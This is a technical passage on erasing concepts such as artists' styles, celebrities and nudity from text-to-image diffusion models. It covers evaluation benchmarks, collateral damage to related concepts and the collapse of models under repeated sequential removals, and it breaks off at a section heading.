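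Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how it applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to monitor compliance with the AI Act.

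The first prohibition covers intimate content that shows an identifiable person without their consent. A prompt doesn't show whether the person has consented, so fine-tuning can't teach a model to make exactly this distinction. A provider could remove nudity altogether, but that would also prevent lawful pictures. Removing named people one by one would protect only those on the list.

Removing names would also not stop many of the tools that prompted the ban, because their users upload a photograph of the victim and need not type the victim's name. Removing nudity itself could still help, but I2P can't test this because it contains only text prompts. A provider that wants to cite concept erasure as a safety measure would therefore also have to test the edited model on uploaded pictures of consenting adults or artificial faces.

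## Measuring what was removed and what was damaged

Anyone deciding whether to accept a removal, such as an artist's lawyer or a provider's safety team, should test the original model alongside the edited one. A score for the edited model means little on its own, because even the original doesn't draw everything a prompt asks for. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) prompted the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 with long descriptions of 50 celebrities that left out their names. A detector failed to find the right celebrity in 92.5% of the pictures, so a failure rate of 97% for an edited model on this test would be weak evidence of forgetting.

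If the original and edited models receive the same prompts and starting noise, each pair of pictures differs only because of the edit. A reasonable acceptance test has six parts.

| Part of the test | Prompts | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The name, in many different sentences | Share of pictures in which a detector finds the target |
| Rewordings | Synonyms, misspellings, descriptions, translations | The same share, next to the original model's |
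| Surrounding concepts | Each close concept separately | Detector accuracy for every concept, not just the average |
| Unrelated subjects | Everyday captions | Share of the items in the prompt that appear in the picture |
| Image quality | All of the above | FID and a score for visible distortions |
| Inspection | A random sample of the above | Viewers' choices between paired pictures, without knowing which model made which |

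### Detecting the target

A detector's count is easier to interpret than a CLIP score. When Garg and Tiwari removed the Starbucks logo, it disappeared from the pictures, but the CLIP score did not fall drastically. CLIP compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, and a coffee cup without its logo still matches most of a prompt about a Starbucks cup. Garg and Tiwari conclude that no particular CLIP score can serve as a threshold for successful removal.

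Detectors also make mistakes. Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to recognise styles and cartoon characters. On labelled test pictures, it was right 82.5% of the time for styles and 83.2% for characters. A second vision-language model was right only 76.1% of the time for styles. If a detector wrongly reported a style in 17.5% of pictures without it, a model that had completely forgotten the style would still appear to produce it in 17.5% of its pictures.

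A model that produces only noise gets a perfect removal score. Lee and colleagues found that after a series of removals, the removal score stayed high while the model stopped producing meaningful pictures. A removal score should therefore be read alongside a retention score from the same model.

When a prompt names the removed concept, the other objects in the prompt should still appear in the picture. Moon and colleagues had a language model list these objects for each prompt, then checked the pictures for them. Concept Ablation kept 60.1% of the objects, and Receler, a method that trains small added modules, kept 49.7%. The original model kept only 56.4%, perhaps because the target concept left less room for the other objects. A score above the original's therefore doesn't show that a model is better.

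### Rewordings

Removal usually looks weaker when the prompt doesn't name the target. After MACE removed everyday objects, Wei and colleagues detected the object in 1.4% of pictures from prompts that named it and 29.5% of pictures from long descriptions. The original model's rates were 94.3% and 76.8%, so the edit also reduced the rate for descriptions, but the drop was much smaller.

Translating a prompt can also bring back a removed concept. Moon and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. After Concept Ablation, the celebrities it was meant to remove still appeared in 2.2% of pictures for the English prompts and 12.8% for the translations. Tests should also include misspellings such as "Van Gough".

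### Neighbours, unrelated subjects and image quality

An average over many concepts can hide the loss of one. If a test covers 59 styles, and accuracy falls to zero on one but stays at 98% on the other 58, the average is still 96.3%. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, describe this pattern in repeated removals, where accuracy on related concepts drops sharply while accuracy on unrelated ones looks fairly stable.

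FID can improve even when a model loses neighbouring concepts. In tests by Wei and colleagues, removing art styles with ESD lowered the FID from 111.1 to 86.4. A lower FID normally indicates better pictures, but accuracy on similar styles fell from 68.7% to 20.0%. The reference set consisted of everyday photographs, so pictures that lost their painterly look probably moved closer to it. Moon and colleagues found a milder case when MACE removed celebrities. The FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, while the share of related words that the model drew correctly halved, from 48.2% to 24.1%.

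Choosing which neighbouring concepts to test is difficult. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, criticise earlier work for testing only a few concepts that researchers assumed to be similar. They propose generating images of every concept in a fixed set after each removal. In one of their examples, making a model draw a child in place of George W. Bush damaged its pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

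Removing a concept can damage related concepts that are hard to predict. When Moon and colleagues removed the cartoon character Pikachu, which is yellow, several models could no longer draw bananas properly. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with four after removal with Concept Ablation and two after removal with ESD. Ten pictures are too few for exact rates, but the result supports testing concepts that share only a colour or shape with the target.

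*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that when a prompt contains two concepts, edited models can apply words describing the erased target to the other concept. In one example, the prompt described a couch as "large", but the models made the donut large instead. With RECE, the description matched the target in about 24% of cases and the preserved concept in about 57%.

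Edits can also change whom a model draws when a prompt says only "a person". Wei and colleagues measured how much closer these pictures were to pictures of men than to pictures of women. The gap was 0.005 for the original model and between 0.007 and 0.014 after ESD, depending on the concept removed. They state that ESD also amplified ethnic bias, but their published CLIP-based figures for ethnic bias fell or stayed level.

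### UnlearnCanvas

Artists' styles are especially hard to score automatically. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. The classifier identified the style of 85.4% of held-out artworks but only 56.7% of images generated by a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the same collection. A style can therefore seem to have been removed when the classifier has only failed to recognise it.

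They therefore built a dataset in which the styles are easy to tell apart. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, such as dogs and towers, and used a commercial photo editor to convert every photograph into 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the dataset and trained classifiers for its styles and objects. The style classifier correctly identified the style of 98% of the fine-tuned model's pictures.

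A removal method then edits this fine-tuned model, and the classifiers score the result with three accuracies.

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures for target prompts that the classifier does *not* assign to the target.
- In-domain retention accuracy is the share of correct labels for other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the removal of a style.
- Cross-domain retention accuracy is the share of correct labels for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the removal of a style.

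The invented grid below shows how to compute them after removing Van Gogh's style. It has one picture for each combination of style and object, and each cell gives the labels that the two classifiers assigned.

| Style in the prompt | Dog | Horse | Tower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (removed) | Cartoon, dog | Van Gogh, horse | Cartoon, tower | Sketch, tree |
| Cartoon | Cartoon, dog | Cartoon, horse | Cartoon, tower | Cartoon, tree |
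| Sketch | Sketch, dog | Cartoon, horse | Cartoon, tree | Cartoon, tree |

Three of the four pictures in the first row have a label other than Van Gogh, so unlearning accuracy is 75%. Of the eight pictures in the other two rows, five have the right style, so in-domain retention is 62.5%, and seven have the right object, so cross-domain retention is 87.5%. The in-domain figure averages 100% for Cartoon and 25% for Sketch, so the developer would have to look at each row to notice that the model has nearly lost the Sketch style.

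The classifiers must also choose one of the known labels, even when a picture shows nothing recognizable. After ESD removed an object, the model often drew shapeless strokes that resembled waves or foliage, and the classifier labelled them "Sea" or "Trees". For almost any target, such a picture counts as a successful removal. When the target was "Sea", similar pictures probably counted as failures, and ESD's unlearning accuracy was relatively low.

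Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for six of them.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
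| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |

ESD and UCE removed styles equally well, but UCE did far more damage to other concepts. Concept Ablation preserved other concepts well but left the target in many pictures. SalUn had the best balance of removal and preservation in this comparison, although it never ranked first on removal.

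Most methods preserved concepts of the same kind as the target better than concepts of the other kind. This is consistent with the finding that the target's close neighbours are damaged most, because the in-domain average covers all 59 other styles, most of which may have little in common with the target.

Removing a combination of style and object was harder still. ESD removed single pairings, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, from 91.4% of pictures. But it also removed the style and the object individually, as accuracy fell to 4.9% for the same style with other objects and to 14.7% for the same object in other styles.

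The dataset's consistency limits how far its results generalize. Each style is the output of one photo filter, learned in a recent round of fine-tuning, whereas Stable Diffusion learned Van Gogh's style from a large and uneven collection of web pictures. A method that works on the filter styles may do better or worse on Van Gogh's.

### Which related concepts suffer

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV, looked for damage in four kinds of related concept:

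- objects that look similar, such as tigers after the removal of "cat";
- artists with a similar style, such as Cézanne after Van Gogh;
- members of the same category, such as guppies and koi after "goldfish";
- things that people often name together, such as the moon after "sun".

In one study, researchers assembled more than 100 concepts with the help of language models and discarded those that image models drew badly. They then removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five methods, wrote over ten prompts for each related concept, and generated ten pictures per prompt. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the right concept. Two of the methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, train the model against prompts designed to bring the removed concept back.

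| Method | Target object still recognised (%) | Similar objects (%) | Similar artists (%) | Paired concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

With every method, accuracy fell more for similar artists than for similar objects. With Receler, accuracy on members of the same category also fell, from 92.1% to 36.7%. UCE did the least damage but left the target object recognisable in two out of five pictures.

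After ESD removed an object, CLIP still recognised it in 24.5% of pictures prompted with its name and 50.5% of those prompted with synonyms, such as "kitten" for "cat". A developer would want the object removed under its synonyms too, and its lookalikes left unharmed, but ESD also weakened the model's pictures of tigers and other lookalikes.

Removing a concept can lower the quality of a model's pictures even when they show the right concept. Amara and colleagues saw misaligned body parts, cropped subjects and a lack of sharpness. After they removed "cat", a score for freedom from distortions fell from 87.7 for the original model to between 72.4 and 74.6 for the three methods they scored. They also asked 11 people from their own institution to compare 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived. The participants preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for quality and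 lack of distortions, but the result was closer to a tie for fit to the prompt.

These figures may overstate the damage for methods that allow a better anchor. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt wherever a method required an anchor, and Bui and colleagues found that empty prompts harm neighbouring concepts more than closely related anchors do. In a few further trials, Amara and colleagues used "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, and neither reliably improved pictures of related concepts. Both are broad categories, though, so these trials don't test closely related anchors.

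Adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve helped more, but distortions remained and the cat gradually reappeared as the list grew. Removing "cat" together with its synonyms seems more promising. For visually similar objects, these joint removals averaged a distortion score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 for removing one concept alone.

### What the reproduction of Concept Ablation confirmed

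Garg and Tiwari's *Unmasking the Veil* tested Concept Ablation using Kumari and colleagues' published code and new prompts from ChatGPT. For Van Gogh and Grumpy Cat, the target's CLIP score fell during training, and the two training variants ranked in the same order as in the original work. These results show that the published code works with other prompts, but the study didn't test whether reimplementing the method from its description would give the same results.

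They set out to reproduce trends, not exact scores. CLIP scores were their only numerical measure, so they did not recompute KID or FID, or check the steep fall in the share of copied pictures, the most striking result in the original work. For memorised images, they averaged only ten pictures per result. They also left out a normalisation step that Kumari and colleagues had used, so even the CLIP scores for these images are not directly comparable with the original ones.

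Besides the leak of a memorised image and the damage to distant concepts, they found that the standard settings for objects did not fully remove well-known logos, which further limits the original claims. They therefore trained all the denoiser's weights to remove the Starbucks logo.

### Do rankings agree?

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark of Moon and colleagues ranks seven methods on nine measures. Three measures test removal, using target prompts, translated prompts, and prompts that a program optimised to bring the target back. The other six cover image quality, fit to the prompt, related concepts and running time. Averaging the published ranks within each group gives the following results, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.

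| Method | All nine measures | Three removal measures | Six other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Receler | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| ESD | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| MACE | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

UCE ranks second to last on removal but first overall, because most of the measures give higher scores to models that change little. Someone who must keep a living artist's style out of a product would choose differently from someone who must keep a general model useful, and the overall rank is not a very good guide for either.

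Rankings agree even less between benchmarks. Four of them tested UCE on art styles. The table gives the original model's rates in brackets.

| Tested by | Target style still recognised | Measure of retention | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.6% (98%) | Other styles | 60.2% (98%) |
| Wei and colleagues | 4.7% (67.8%) | Similar styles | 30.2% (68.7%) |
| Amara and colleagues | 21.1% (72.3%) | Similar artists | 61.0% (69.0%) |
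| Moon and colleagues | 36.3% (63.8%) | Related words | 69.6% (69.8%) |

UCE appears to remove the target thoroughly but damage other concepts in the first two benchmarks, and to do less damage but remove the target incompletely in the last two. Its calculation depends directly on the anchor and the list of concepts to preserve, so different choices of either could explain the reversal. The retention tests also differ, since many of the dictionary words that Moon and colleagues used do not name a style.

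Results for Concept Ablation also vary between studies. Moon and colleagues found that it left 41.3% of target styles recognisable and hardly affected related words. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it left only 13.6% recognisable, but accuracy on similar styles fell from 68.7% to 27.7%. Their runs took 2,956 seconds per style and 568 seconds per object, and the method removed very little when the targets were objects. Longer training may explain both the stronger removal of styles and the greater damage to similar ones. MACE preserved other styles best of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but Moon and colleagues found that it preserved related words much less well than UCE and Concept Ablation did.

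ESD's results are more consistent. In all three benchmarks that tested both methods, ESD removed styles more thoroughly than Concept Ablation and clearly damaged other concepts. The broader trade-off between removal and retention also recurs, so a published score for only one of them is of little use in judging a method.

Researchers have begun to standardise the test settings. Wu and colleagues report the CLIP score, FID and LPIPS separately for removed concepts, retained concepts and everyday captions, with 100 removed and 100 retained concepts per test. They compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's, so a change towards photographs doesn't count as an improvement. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library that tests twelve methods on nine measures, nearly all on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and records every setting. Its public leaderboard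 so far compares the methods only on removing nudity.

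## Why removing concepts one after another ruins a model

Providers rarely receive all removal requests at once. A parent may object to violent pictures this week, and an artist may object to a copied style next month. Continual unlearning means handling these requests one after another on the same model. Lee and colleagues set three requirements for it: each edit must remove the concept just named, every earlier target must stay removed, and the model must keep all its other abilities.

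Selective Amnesia uses methods from continual learning to remove a single concept once. In continual unlearning, removal requests arrive one after another, and a developer can try to meet them with any removal method. Unlike a network in continual learning, the model already knows both the concept to remove and the concepts to keep. Lee and colleagues expect this to increase the risk of interference between these concepts.

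### Updating the last model or starting again

When the $n$-th request arrives, the developer can remove the new concept from the model that has already lost $n-1$ concepts, which is called sequential removal, or go back to the original model and remove all $n$ concepts together, which is called simultaneous or joint removal.

Sequential removal trains on one concept per request, so the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests. Joint removal repeats the removal of all earlier concepts with each new request. Lee and colleagues report that its total number of training steps grows faster than the number of requests, and they consider the computation required prohibitive.

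Removing each concept from the latest model takes less training time than restarting from the original weights at every request and removing all the concepts requested so far. As a rough estimate, suppose that Concept Ablation takes five minutes to remove one concept and $n$ times as long to remove $n$ together, in line with the longer training that Kumari and colleagues used for four characters. Twelve requests then take one hour in sequence. Restarting each time takes $1+2+\dots+12 = 78$ units of five minutes, or six and a half hours. For 100 requests, the totals are a little over eight hours in sequence and about seventeen and a half days with restarts. Restarting also requires the developer to keep the original weights and a record of every earlier request.

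Computing time is much less of a problem for methods that calculate the new weights directly. UCE needs under a minute, so a developer could start again from the original model and remove the whole list of concepts whenever a new request arrives. However, one calculation can handle only a limited number of concepts, and for UCE that limit lay somewhere between 100 and 500 artists.

### How the damage appears

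Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the problem in *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*. They used ESD to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Cézanne in turn. After each removal, they generated a picture from the same prompt for a still life of sunflowers in Van Gogh's style. After the first removal, the picture still showed what the prompt described. After the second, it was mainly a portrait, with the sunflowers as a minor element. The later pictures matched the prompt even less.

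Han and colleagues use the term entity forgetting for the model's gradual loss of the ability to draw things such as sunflowers, even though every request was to remove a painter's style. They suspect that concepts are so interconnected that removing one also shifts others. In this example, removing styles damaged an object, though a single prompt can't show how common the effect is.

Lee and colleagues measured the damage on the fine-tuned model from UnlearnCanvas. They removed 12 styles in a random order and, in a separate run, 12 objects. In both runs, they tested retention on another 12 styles and 8 objects that they never tried to remove. After each removal, they generated 40 pictures for every style they were checking and 60 for every object.

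Lee and colleagues tested Concept Ablation and EraseDiff, a later method that adds a second level of optimisation. Both did well on the first request. Removal scores stayed high on later requests, but accuracy on the held-out styles and objects dropped sharply after only a handful of removals. Lee and colleagues plot this retention as curves without giving the values. After twelve removals, the model no longer produced meaningful pictures. Removing the concepts all at once preserved more, especially concepts of a different kind from the targets, such as objects after the removal of styles.

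Other methods fail in the same way. *Distill, Forget, Repeat* (2025) reports a "retention collapse" for ESD-x and MACE over ten successive requests. Wu and colleagues give exact figures for a longer sequence, in which they removed 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, with "person" as the anchor. The model was meant to retain another 100 celebrities. A vision-language model then named the people in the resulting pictures. The FID in the table compares the edited model's pictures for everyday captions with the original model's.

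| Method | Removed celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score, everyday captions | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.52 | 0.0 |
| ESD-x | 23.0 | 12.9 | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.28 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.14 | 107.2 |

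After Concept Ablation, the judge recognised none of the celebrities the model should have kept, although pictures for everyday captions still mostly matched their text. Sculpting Memory, which was designed to remove many concepts, showed the same pattern, with 0.3% of retained celebrities recognised and a CLIP score of 25.26. By contrast, SPEED kept most of the celebrities that its calculation protects but did more harm to everyday scenes, which it does not protect. UCE and RECE damaged both the retained celebrities and everyday scenes.

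Results for UCE also allow a rough comparison between joint and sequential removal. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues removed 100 artists at once, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08. When Wu and colleagues removed 100 styles one after another, it fell from 26.52 to 13.97. The two experiments used different preservation lists and evidently scored pictures differently, so only the sizes of the falls are comparable. The fall was about ten times as large with sequential removal.

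The figures depend heavily on the settings and the model. Wu and colleagues ran Concept Ablation with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, about six times the standard value of Kumari and colleagues, which may exaggerate the damage. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has the same type of text encoder as v1.4, ESD-x left 79.2% of the removed celebrities and 58.2% of the retained ones recognisable, so the model had changed far less. On v2.1, which uses a different text encoder, UCE left 68.2% of the retained celebrities recognisable, compared with 75.6% for the original model, but it also left 47.0% of the removed ones recognisable. Models therefore don't always collapse after 100 edits, though these two avoided collapse largely because the removals were weak.

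### Drift away from the original weights

Lee and colleagues trace the failure to parameter drift, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones:

$$\lVert\theta_n - \theta\rVert_2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_n$ for the weights after $n$ requests. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. *An Empirical Exploration of Continual Unlearning for Image Generation*, a workshop paper, already gives the same diagnosis.

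After one removal with Concept Ablation, the sequential and joint models were about equally far from the original. With further removal requests, the sequential model moved much further away, while the joint model's distance stayed nearly constant. Lee and colleagues also removed each concept separately from a fresh copy of the original. Each of these single-concept models was about as far from the original as the joint models, which had lost several concepts.

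So some weights close to the original satisfy several requests at once, but sequential training ends far from them. Longer training alone doesn't explain this. The total compute for joint removal grows faster than the number of requests, so the joint runs must also get longer, yet they don't end noticeably further from the original.

How far a sequence of edits travels depends on the directions of the updates as well as their lengths. Suppose that twelve updates each have length 1. If all of them point the same way, the total drift is 12. If each is at right angles to all the others, it is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. In general, if every pair of updates has the same cosine $\rho$, the drift is

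$$\sqrt{12 + 132\,\rho}$$

because each of the 12 updates forms a pair with 11 others. Even a slight agreement of $\rho = 0.1$ raises the total from 3.5 to 5.0. Opposing updates would partly cancel and leave a smaller drift.

To connect drift with lost abilities, Lee and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Let $L$ be the ordinary diffusion loss on the concepts to keep. Then

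$$\lvert L(\theta_n) - L(\theta)\rvert \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\theta_n-\theta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta_n-\theta\rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the slope at the original weights, which should be close to zero after successful training. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature, and $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest curvature in any direction. If the slope is zero and $\lVert H\rVert$ is 2, the loss can change by at most the square of the drift. In the example above, this limit is 1 for a single update, 12 for twelve updates at right angles to each other, and 144 for twelve in the same direction.

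The bound limits the damage that a small drift can do, but it does not prove that a large drift causes damage, because a model's weights can move a long way in a direction that hardly affects its pictures. The expansion also leaves out higher-order terms, which matter more as the weights move away, so it is least reliable for the heavily edited models whose failure it is meant to explain. Because $L$ averages over all the concepts to be kept, it can stay low while one of them disappears.

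Lee and colleagues tested the curvature by adding random noise to the original weights and dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the weights. The ratio was 0.004 for the smallest noise and 0.027 for the largest. They conclude that the original model lies in a smooth basin, where the size of the update matters most. But the bound depends on the worst direction, and a random change to millions of weights falls mostly in directions that matter little. Training to remove a concept does not choose its direction at random. A flat basin would also make a model hard to damage, so it explains why one removal is harmless better than it explains why the model collapses after twelve.

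Some of the add-ons that Lee and colleagues tested, such as a penalty on changing the weights, reduced drift and improved retention. This supports the diagnosis better than the bound does.

Drift is one number for the whole model, so it also can't be used to predict which concepts will be damaged. To find out, Lee and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism" and compared the damage to each remaining style with how similar its text embedding was to that of the removed style. Styles with more similar embeddings had lower accuracy afterwards, and their keys and values in cross-attention had changed more.

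They attribute this to the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, since multiplying by a matrix cannot pull two nearby embeddings arbitrarily far apart. Suppose an edit moves the target's key by 3, and a neighbour's embedding lies 0.5 from the target's. If the matrix added to $W_K$ stretches any difference by at most a factor of 2, the shifts of the two keys can differ by at most 1, so the neighbour's key must move by at least 2.

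### How leftover changes add up

Wu and colleagues start with the concepts missing from the preservation lists of methods such as UCE and SPEED. SPEED protects its list most strictly, by restricting each edit to directions in which the listed embeddings have almost no component. But the guarantee covers only those embeddings and their combinations, so the model's response to any other prompt can shift a little with each edit. Wu and colleagues call the accumulated shift update noise, and they break it down for edits to the value matrix $W_V$.

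1. Edit number $i$ adds a matrix to $W_V$. For one target described by one word piece, this matrix has the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, like a merged adapter of Lyu and colleagues. The product of $\beta_i$ with a prompt's embedding $c$ determines how strongly the prompt triggers the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the edit pushes the output.
2. After $N$ edits, the output for $c$ has shifted by the sum of all the pushes, $\sum_i \alpha_i(\beta_i^{\top}c)$. The noise is the squared length of this sum minus the squared length of the one push that was meant for $c$. For a prompt unrelated to any target, no push was intended, so the whole shift is noise.
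3. Multiplying out the square gives one term for every pair of edits $i$ and $j$, apart from the intended push paired with itself:

$$(\beta_i^{\top}c)\,(\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j)\,(\beta_j^{\top}c)$$

4. The embedding $c$ splits into a part that points along the anchor's embedding and a remainder at right angles to it. A prompt about a woman on a bicycle, for example, may have a sizeable part along "person".
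5. The terms now fall into three groups: those that involve only the anchor part, those that involve only the remainder, and those that mix the two.

The anchor group grows because the edits all use the same anchor. If "person" slightly triggers each edit, every request shifts all prompts that resemble "person" again. The anchor "art" shifted this way in the earlier UCE example, when it was missing from the preservation list.

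In the remainder group, the result depends on whether different edits push in similar directions. Suppose that a prompt triggers each of 100 edits with strength 0.1, and that each $\alpha_i$ has length 1. The squared shift is $100\times0.1^2 = 1$ if all the pushes are at right angles to each other, and $(100\times0.1)^2 = 100$ if they all point the same way. The difference comes from the terms that pair one edit with another, which number 9,900, while only 100 pair an edit with itself. Some of the 9,900 can also be negative, in which case the edits partly cancel.

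This explanation also accounts for damage to concepts removed earlier. After 100 edits with some of the methods, a prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of the intended portrait of an ordinary person. The replacement for each removed concept depends on weights that later edits keep changing. If those edits spoil the model's response to "person", they can spoil the replacements too.

Wu and colleagues tested the decomposition by changing SPEED in two ways. After removing 100 celebrities, the original method had an FID of 107.2 on everyday captions. Requiring each edit to leave the anchor unchanged too lowered the FID to 48.6, steering new edits away from the main output directions of past ones lowered it to 59.7, and doing both lowered it to 46.2. The anchor was therefore probably the larger source of damage in this sequence, although the two sources overlap.

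Direct measurements of the noise are less convincing. With SPEED, the noise grew steadily on everyday captions, "person" and Tom Cruise as the pictures got worse. But UCE ended with slightly less noise than the improved version of SPEED on the captions and Tom Cruise, while producing far worse pictures. Wu and colleagues disclose that they plot UCE's noise at twice its measured value, which makes its curve end above the improved version's. They also acknowledge that the measure alone cannot rank different methods. It covers only the value matrices, so it misses damage to the keys and other parts of the network.

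The derivation applies only to direct calculations with a single-token target, but the failure it addresses is broader. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the weights in many small steps, and the total change need not have the simple form $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$. ESD does not use a named anchor, although it measures every target against the same prompt-free prediction. Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their two constraints to fine-tuning methods.

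### Telling drift and interference apart

In both explanations, the model collapses because changes that are tolerable individually become harmful when they add up, and the damage is greater when the updates point in similar directions. The algebra is also similar, because the length of a sum of weight updates and the noise in a prompt's output both depend on the overlap between pairs of updates.

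Drift counts every change in the weights equally, whatever its effect on the pictures, while interference counts a change only to the extent that a given prompt triggers it. Within the value matrices, low drift guarantees low interference, because a small change to a matrix cannot move any output far. Drift can be high without much interference, though, because the changes may lie in directions that few prompts use.

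Improvements from the published remedies are consistent with either explanation, because the remedies tend to affect both quantities. Steering an edit away from past output directions removes part of the edit, so it can't make the edit longer. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their old values also limits how far any prompt's output can shift.

A better test would hold the drift constant and vary the interference. A researcher could remove the same twelve celebrities in the same order from two copies of a model, using "a person" as the anchor for every celebrity in one copy and a different ordinary person for each celebrity in the other. The anchors should be about equally close to their targets, and the researcher would adjust the updates so that both final models are equally far from the original and remove the celebrities equally well. If distance causes the damage, both models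 should lose about the same number of other concepts. If the shared anchor causes it, the model with twelve different anchors should lose fewer.

A control that takes less compute would be to add random noise to the original weights, with the same total length as the drift after twelve sequential removals, and then generate pictures. If these pictures remained good while the sequentially edited model's were ruined, the collapse would have to depend on the direction of the updates as well as the length of the drift.

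## Methods for handling a sequence of removal requests

Most remedies for the collapse are additions to an existing removal method. Lee and colleagues tested four of them on the sequences of twelve styles and twelve objects that had made Concept Ablation collapse: penalizing the size of each update, training only selected weights, merging separately edited models, and projecting gradients away from related concepts. They again published the results only as curves, so only the ranking of the methods is certain.

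### Smaller and more selective updates

The simplest addition penalises the size of each update. For request number $n$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{removal}}(\theta') + \lambda\,\lVert\theta'-\theta_{n-1}\rVert_p^p$$

where $\theta_{n-1}$ stands for the weights after the previous request. With $p=1$, the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, and training tends to leave many weights alone. With $p=2$, it is the sum of the squared changes, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Changing one weight by 0.4 costs 0.4 with $p=1$ and 0.16 with $p=2$. Changing four weights by 0.1 each still costs 0.4 with $p=1$ but only 0.04 with $p=2$.

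Unlike EWC, this penalty treats all weights as equally important. It also measures each update from the previous model, so several small updates in the same direction can add up to a large drift. Measuring from the original weights would limit the total drift but would also pull the model back towards weights that can still generate the concepts removed earlier.

Selective fine-tuning changes only the weights that matter most to the current removal. It scores weight $i$ by

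$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{removal}}}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

which estimates how much the removal loss would change if the weight were zero. Training then changes only a chosen percentage of weights with the highest scores. SalUn's mask uses the gradient alone, so the two methods can select different weights. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6 here, far more than a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.9, although SalUn would rank the second weight higher.

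### Merging separately edited models

An operator can also remove each concept from a fresh copy of the original model and then combine the copies. Lee and colleagues keep only the largest weight changes in each copy and average the results. Each copy is close to the original, so the average is too. Merging gave better overall retention than the other two remedies described so far.

However, averaging can weaken the removals. When Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original model to an edited one, pictures of the target hardly changed until a certain point, which differed between concepts, and then the target suddenly disappeared. A plain average of two edited models applies each edit at half strength, so a concept that disappears only at 70% strength would remain. Each edit's share shrinks as requests are added, and the operator would have to scale the edits up again,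 which increases the drift.

### Projecting gradients away from related concepts

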